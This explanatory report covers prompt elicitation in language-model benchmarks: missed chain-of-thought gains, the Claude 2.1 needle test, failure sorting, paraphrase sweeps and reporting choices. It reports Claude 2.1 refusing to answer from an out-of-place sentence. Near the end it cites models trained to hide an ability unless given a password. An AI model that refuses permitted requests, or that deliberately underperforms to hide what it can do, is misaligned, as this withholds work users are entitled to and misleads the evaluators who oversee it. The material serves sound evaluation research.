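Someone may have tried a phrase like this before 2022 and given up. No such trial is known, but failed trials rarely get published, and a trial could have given a discouraging result for several reasons.

An evaluator who had tried the phrase earlier would most likely have missed its effect by using a small model, since it did almost nothing for models with 13 billion weights or fewer. Worked examples would have looked even worse, because Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote "fluent but illogical" reasoning and scored lower than when they answered directly.

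Prices encouraged people to use small models. Until September 2022, OpenAI charged 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for Davinci, the largest size of GPT-3, but 0.6 cents for Curie and 0.12 cents for Babbage. Reynolds and McDonell, who mention a limited budget, ran their translation test on Curie and Babbage. An evaluator who tested a step-by-step phrase on arithmetic with those two models would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

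The marking could also hide a real gain. Nye and colleagues asked a model with 137 billion weights to predict the output of short Python programs. It got 11% right when it answered directly. With three worked examples, it traced each program line by line, but its accuracy was roughly zero because it labelled the final value "v0", the name used inside the program, while the marking program looked for "output". When they changed the marking to look for "v0", the score was 26.5%. Anyone who had seen only the near-zero score would have concluded that writing out the steps had ruined the model's performance.

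### What one more run would have cost

Only Reynolds and McDonell are known to have given cost as a reason, saying they tested a single benchmark "due to budget and time constraints".

A run of "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K was cheap, though. Suppose that a question with its template takes about 80 tokens, that the model writes the full 128 tokens allowed, and that the answer phrase and the answer take another 20. OpenAI charged for tokens the model read as well as those it wrote, and the second stage has to read everything from the first again. Each question then uses

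(80 + 128) + (80 + 128 + 20) = 436 tokens,

and all 1,319 test questions use about 575,000. At the mid-2022 price of 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, the run costs

575 × $0.06 ≈ $35.

Running MultiArith's 600 questions would cost less than $16. Evaluators already routinely did runs with eight bare-answer examples, which would cost roughly as much as a run with the phrase because the model has to process all eight examples again for every question.

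Price was not a major obstacle, even in 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain't cheap* lists a $100 monthly plan with 2 million tokens and a free allowance of 100,000 tokens. At about 100 tokens for a direct answer and 436 for one with reasoning, the free allowance would have been enough to test both prompts on about 185 problems. That sample is large enough to detect the original GPT-3's 16-point gain on MultiArith, which would be about five standard errors.

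Reynolds and McDonell proposed a much more expensive method. After every token GPT-3 wrote, they had it calculate how likely "Thus, the correct answer is" was to come next, to decide when the reasoning had finished. If each check means paying for the whole text again, a reply of 128 tokens uses about 19,000 tokens, and a GSM8K run costs about $1,500. Kojima and colleagues avoided these checks by letting the model write until it stopped or reached the limit, then asking for the answer. Cost may help explain why Reynolds and McDonell published no scores, but it doesn't explain why nobody else tried a simpler version.

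Kamradt's test of Claude 2.1 reportedly cost about $1,000, nearly 30 times as much as the GSM8K run. This is plausible for 1,225 prompts averaging around 100,000 tokens, and works out at about $8 per million tokens. Few people would pay that again to see whether another prompt did better, though the amount would have been trivial for Anthropic. But at the same rate, a prompt of 200,000 tokens costs about $1.60, so someone could have tried an edit on ten of the failed cells for about $16.

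### Why the Claude 2.1 problem went unnoticed before release

Kamradt had good reason not to use a special prompt for Claude, because it would have spoiled the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, which he had tested two weeks earlier. *LLM Context Length Testing* describes the same procedure for both models, and he probably used the same prompt too. In the GPT-4 test, he spent extra money running the longer texts twice with the same prompt to get a larger sample.

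Evaluators also generally couldn't write the opening of GPT-4's reply, so a test built for GPT-4 had no obvious place for the edit. Claude let them write its opening, but only someone who knew Claude well would have thought to do it. This explanation is an inference.

Kamradt's chart gives only a percentage for each cell, with no separate category for refusals, so a refusal looks the same as a wrong answer. A reader could easily blame the low scores on a memory problem, which many people already expected. The Decoder compared the result to GPT-4 Turbo's and judged retrieval from long texts basically useless wherever reliability mattered. People have less reason to check the prompt when a bad score confirms what they already believe.

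Durner suspected that the test was biased. He believed the testers supported retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program first picks out the relevant passages, and thought the unrelated needle reflected that support. This is speculation, and GPT-4 Turbo did far better on the same kind of test.

Anthropic probably missed the problem because its own tests didn't contain sentences like Kamradt's needle. The questions in its September 2023 long-document study were about information that belonged in the documents. If Anthropic tested Claude 2.1's recall in a similar way, it would not have seen the model's reluctance to answer from an out-of-place sentence. The study's design is documented, but its similarity to the release tests is an inference. Anthropic's tests for unsupported claims would not have revealed the problem either, since they rewarded caution.

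Two months before the release, Anthropic had advised developers to have Claude copy out relevant quotes before answering, a technique close to the eventual fix. But the measured gain on Claude 2 had been small, so neither Anthropic nor Kamradt had much reason to think a similar edit could add 71 points on another test, or to try one before the low score appeared.

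## How can an evaluator check that a cheap edit has not been missed?

No single check would have caught all the known cases. Reading Claude 2.1's failed replies would have pointed to its problem, but the failed replies on MultiArith were ordinary wrong numbers. The table shows whether each of four inexpensive checks would have caught four of the jumps described earlier. Several entries are judgements, because nobody ran the check at the time.

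| Check | MultiArith (17.7% to 78.7%) | StrategyQA (12.7% to 54.3%) | Claude 2.1 needle test (27% to 98%) | NameIndex (21% to 97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the failures | no | yes, unreadable answers | yes, refusals | no |
| Ask for written reasoning | yes | raises the score but hides the cause | unclear | probably |
| Use the developer's recommended prompt | no | no | perhaps partly | no |
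| Move or repeat the question | at most partly | no | unclear | yes |

### Sorting the failures

An evaluator can sort failures by reading a sample of the items that scored zero and deciding whether the model answered wrongly, declined to answer, or wrote something the marking program couldn't read. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends similar categories. When there are too many replies to read, it suggests searching for typical refusal phrases or having a language model scan the replies, after checking the model's labels against human ones.

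A small sample is enough to find a common cause. If a share *q* of the failures has the same cause, the chance that *n* randomly chosen failures include no example of it is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

An evaluator who reads ten failed replies chosen at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a cause behind half the failures. For a cause behind a fifth of the failures, the chance is 11% with ten replies and 1% with twenty. If refusals made up most of Claude 2.1's failures, as Anthropic's account implies, ten replies would almost certainly have included several. The evaluator would then have had to rerun those items with another prompt to distinguish reluctance to answer from real failures to find the answer.

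A score well below chance is a warning even before anyone reads the replies. StrategyQA's 12.7% was one example, since guessing would give about 50%. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reports another from a test that asked text-davinci-002 which of two words rhymed with a third. The model scored 85% when a colon came before the two options but 8% when a comma did, so the 8% can't be a fair measure of how well it recognized rhymes.

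Sorting the failures on MultiArith would have put nearly all of them under "wrong". For example, "3 days" is a readable but incorrect answer to the problem about Megan's candy. The best clue to a missed edit was that the model did much better on problems that did not need several steps.

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tells evaluators in its *Autonomy Evals Guide* to correct easily fixable failures during the test. It warns that the result will be too high if they wrongly treat a real failure as fixable. The result can also be too low if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure. MultiArith is a good example of the second problem.

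### Changing the prompt even when the failures look real

Evaluators therefore need to try some edits whatever the failures look like. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute has its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, and try every prompt technique that could help, including chain of thought. One run with "Let's think step by step" would have revealed the arithmetic gain.

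An evaluator can first check whether a newer model already reasons without being asked, by counting how many of its answers are long. This needs no answer key. Ariel and colleagues found that on mathematics, the share of long answers in 50 questions correlated at 0.99 with the share in the full test. If almost all the answers are short, asking for reasoning may raise the score a lot.

The developer's own advice is a less reliable guide. An evaluator who copied the direct-answer prompts in the GPT-3 paper would have missed the arithmetic gain. Anthropic's 2023 advice to extract quotes first might have recovered part of the 71-point gain on the needle test, but Claude 2.1 could still have declined a request made in the user's message.

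An evaluator can run the test once more with the prompt repeated in the input, which would have exposed the problem on NameIndex. Repeating the prompt is less likely to raise the score of a model that reasons before answering.

### Choosing and testing a phrase on different items

An evaluator who tries many phrases will find some that raise the score only by luck. The International Network calls tuning a prompt on the items used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". As a starting point, it recommends three separate sets: 2 to 5 items for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% of the items for comparing prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. The number of items in each set matters more than the percentage.

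Reserving a quarter of MultiArith's 600 problems for the final score would provide 150 problems. At 79% accuracy, the score's standard error would be about 3.3 points, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 61 points but too large to rank the best few phrases.

The final set also has to differ from the others in ways that could change how well the added phrase works. Every cell of the Claude 2.1 grid used the same needle. If Anthropic had chosen its sentence on half the cells and reported results on the other half, the score would still have been about 98%. Anthropic would not have learned that the sentence worked less well for other needles, such as Dhinakaran and Jolley's changing number.

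Evaluators need to read some of the answers marked correct as well as those marked wrong, because testing on new items doesn't protect against a phrase that exploits the marking program. Zhou and colleagues found a rhyming instruction that only made the model repeat the given word, and it would have scored just as well on any number of new words.

### Testing many wordings

An evaluator can also replace the single prompt with dozens of equivalent ones. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label. They drew 10 formats at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread between the best and worst scores. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. In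 one task, dropping the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

Ten formats are not enough to find the full spread in scores. Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing 20 formats instead of 10 would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. They also built a search that tests the formats most likely to be the best or worst on more items. They used it to cover 320 formats on GPT-3.5, at an average cost of under $10 per task, and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

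Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the task instructions, then removed the incorrect paraphrases by hand. This left about 240 per task for a set of simple language tasks and 175 for a harder set. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks. With the best paraphrase for each task, text-davinci-002 scored above 90% on 8 of the 10 simple tasks.

In the main experiment, with 16 open models, each paraphrase was tested on only 100 items. By luck alone, the best of 240 equally good paraphrases could look as much as 14 points better than it was. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the winning prompt on new items.

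Both methods would probably have missed "Let's think step by step", because they keep the meaning of the original instruction. An evaluator who tries 320 ways of punctuating a direct-answer prompt is still only testing direct answers. Tests with many wordings measure how much an evaluator's arbitrary choices affect the score, but to find missed ability, the evaluator also needs prompts that make the model do something different.

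### How much of the sensitivity comes from marking?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that rigid marking had exaggerated these effects. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared the usual marking methods with a judge, a language model that decides whether a reply matches the correct answer.

The table shows how closely the model rankings agreed between templates, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. Each row compares the same models under both methods.

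| Benchmark | Usual marking | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (multiple choice) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (written answers) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (written answers) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Scores became steadier too. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2 across the templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

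In the multiple-choice results, switching to the judge changed the scoring method and also let the models write replies. The usual method compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge read text the model had written. On GPQA, Hua and colleagues told the judge to ignore any explanation, which suggests that some replies contained one. NarrativeQA is a cleaner comparison because both methods marked written replies, and the judge still helped a lot. On MATH, the ordinary program could already recognize different forms of the same expression, and the judge made no difference.

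Average scores can stay stable while results on individual questions change. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result with every template, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several other studies in which paraphrasing changed individual answers while overall accuracy stayed stable.

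The dispute is not settled. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that frontier models are sensitive to prompts in much the same way as smaller open models. In any case, a judge would not have fixed either of the two main cases, because GPT-4 was already marking Claude 2.1's replies, and no competent judge would accept "3 days" as the answer to the question about Megan's candy.

Judges also need prompts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether features of a judge prompt, such as its length, syntax or choice of verb, predicted how well different models agreed when marking with it. These features predicted agreement no better than chance. An evaluator therefore can't pick a reliable judge prompt by its style and has to compare the marks it produces with human ones.

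More lenient marking must also treat right and wrong answers alike. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each multiple-choice option by its best paraphrase, so that an option would not lose only because it was awkwardly worded. When only the correct option had paraphrases, scores rose by 5 to 9 points, but that increase is not evidence of what the models knew.

### Which score to report

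Mizrahi and colleagues argue that whether to use the best prompt's score depends on what the score is for. It suits a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product. It also suits tests for dangerous abilities, since people who want to misuse a model can search for good prompts too. The AI Security Institute gives this as a reason for its protocol, and says that elicitation techniques, which include tools as well as prompts, can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute.

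For model developers, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average over many paraphrases, which shows how well a model copes with different wordings. The two figures can be far apart. On a rhyming task, the open model Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best paraphrase and 17% on average. For products that let users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

combined = best × (1 − (best − average)).

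For Falcon this gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.32, so the model loses more than half its best score for being unreliable.

An evaluator who wants to know how well a model works for users should test prompts like the ones users write, because a benchmark's own prompt may produce higher scores. In the tests of OpenAI models, the original prompts beat the estimated average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases, and on the davinci model they scored 21 points higher on average.

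Model comparisons usually use one fixed prompt, but Sclar and colleagues doubt that this is fair, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. They compared LLaMA-2-13B with the larger LLaMA-2-70B. When one model led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. They recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) also found that better prompts changed the order of models on five of seven benchmarks.

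The International Network holds that marking should always be the same for every model, but that prompts can differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do. A fixed prompt is still useful for tracking scores over time, but it can't show which model is better in general. To find that out, an evaluator could try the same list of phrases on every model, then compare the models on new items, using the phrase that worked best for each.

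Readers need to know the prompt to interpret any of these scores. Mizrahi and colleagues noted that the papers on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose their instruction templates, and the 2026 survey by Reuel and colleagues shows that settings are still usually missing. Official standards are only starting to appear. NIST announced a first draft of voluntary US guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March.

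### What a search can rule out

No finite search can show that a better phrase doesn't exist. If an evaluator draws *n* phrases at random from a pool and none raises the score, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of the phrases in the pool would raise it. That limit is about 12% for 24 phrases and 1% for 300. In a large pool, 1% could still be many phrases, and the limit doesn't apply to phrases outside the pool.

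Searching near a good prompt may not help an evaluator find a better one. Sclar and colleagues made two small formatting changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the three scores came in random order.

Prompting also can't reveal everything a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, examples and prefills revealed the ability moderately well, but fine-tuning worked best.

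An evaluator can still report how quickly further prompt changes stopped raising the score. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* found an average improvement of 6% from better prompts. Chain of thought was the most efficient method, and more advanced automatic searches added less. Similarly, the search by Zhou and colleagues improved on "Let's think step by step" by only about 3 points on MultiArith with text-davinci-002.

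But one kind of edit can stop raising scores while another kind would still raise them a lot. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 gained almost nothing from extra bare-answer examples, yet it scored 45 points higher with the phrase than with those examples. The International Network asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, and the AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results. Such a record for GPT-3 in 2020 would have listed runs with many different numbers of examples but none with written reasoning, so a reader could have noticed that written reasoning was untested.
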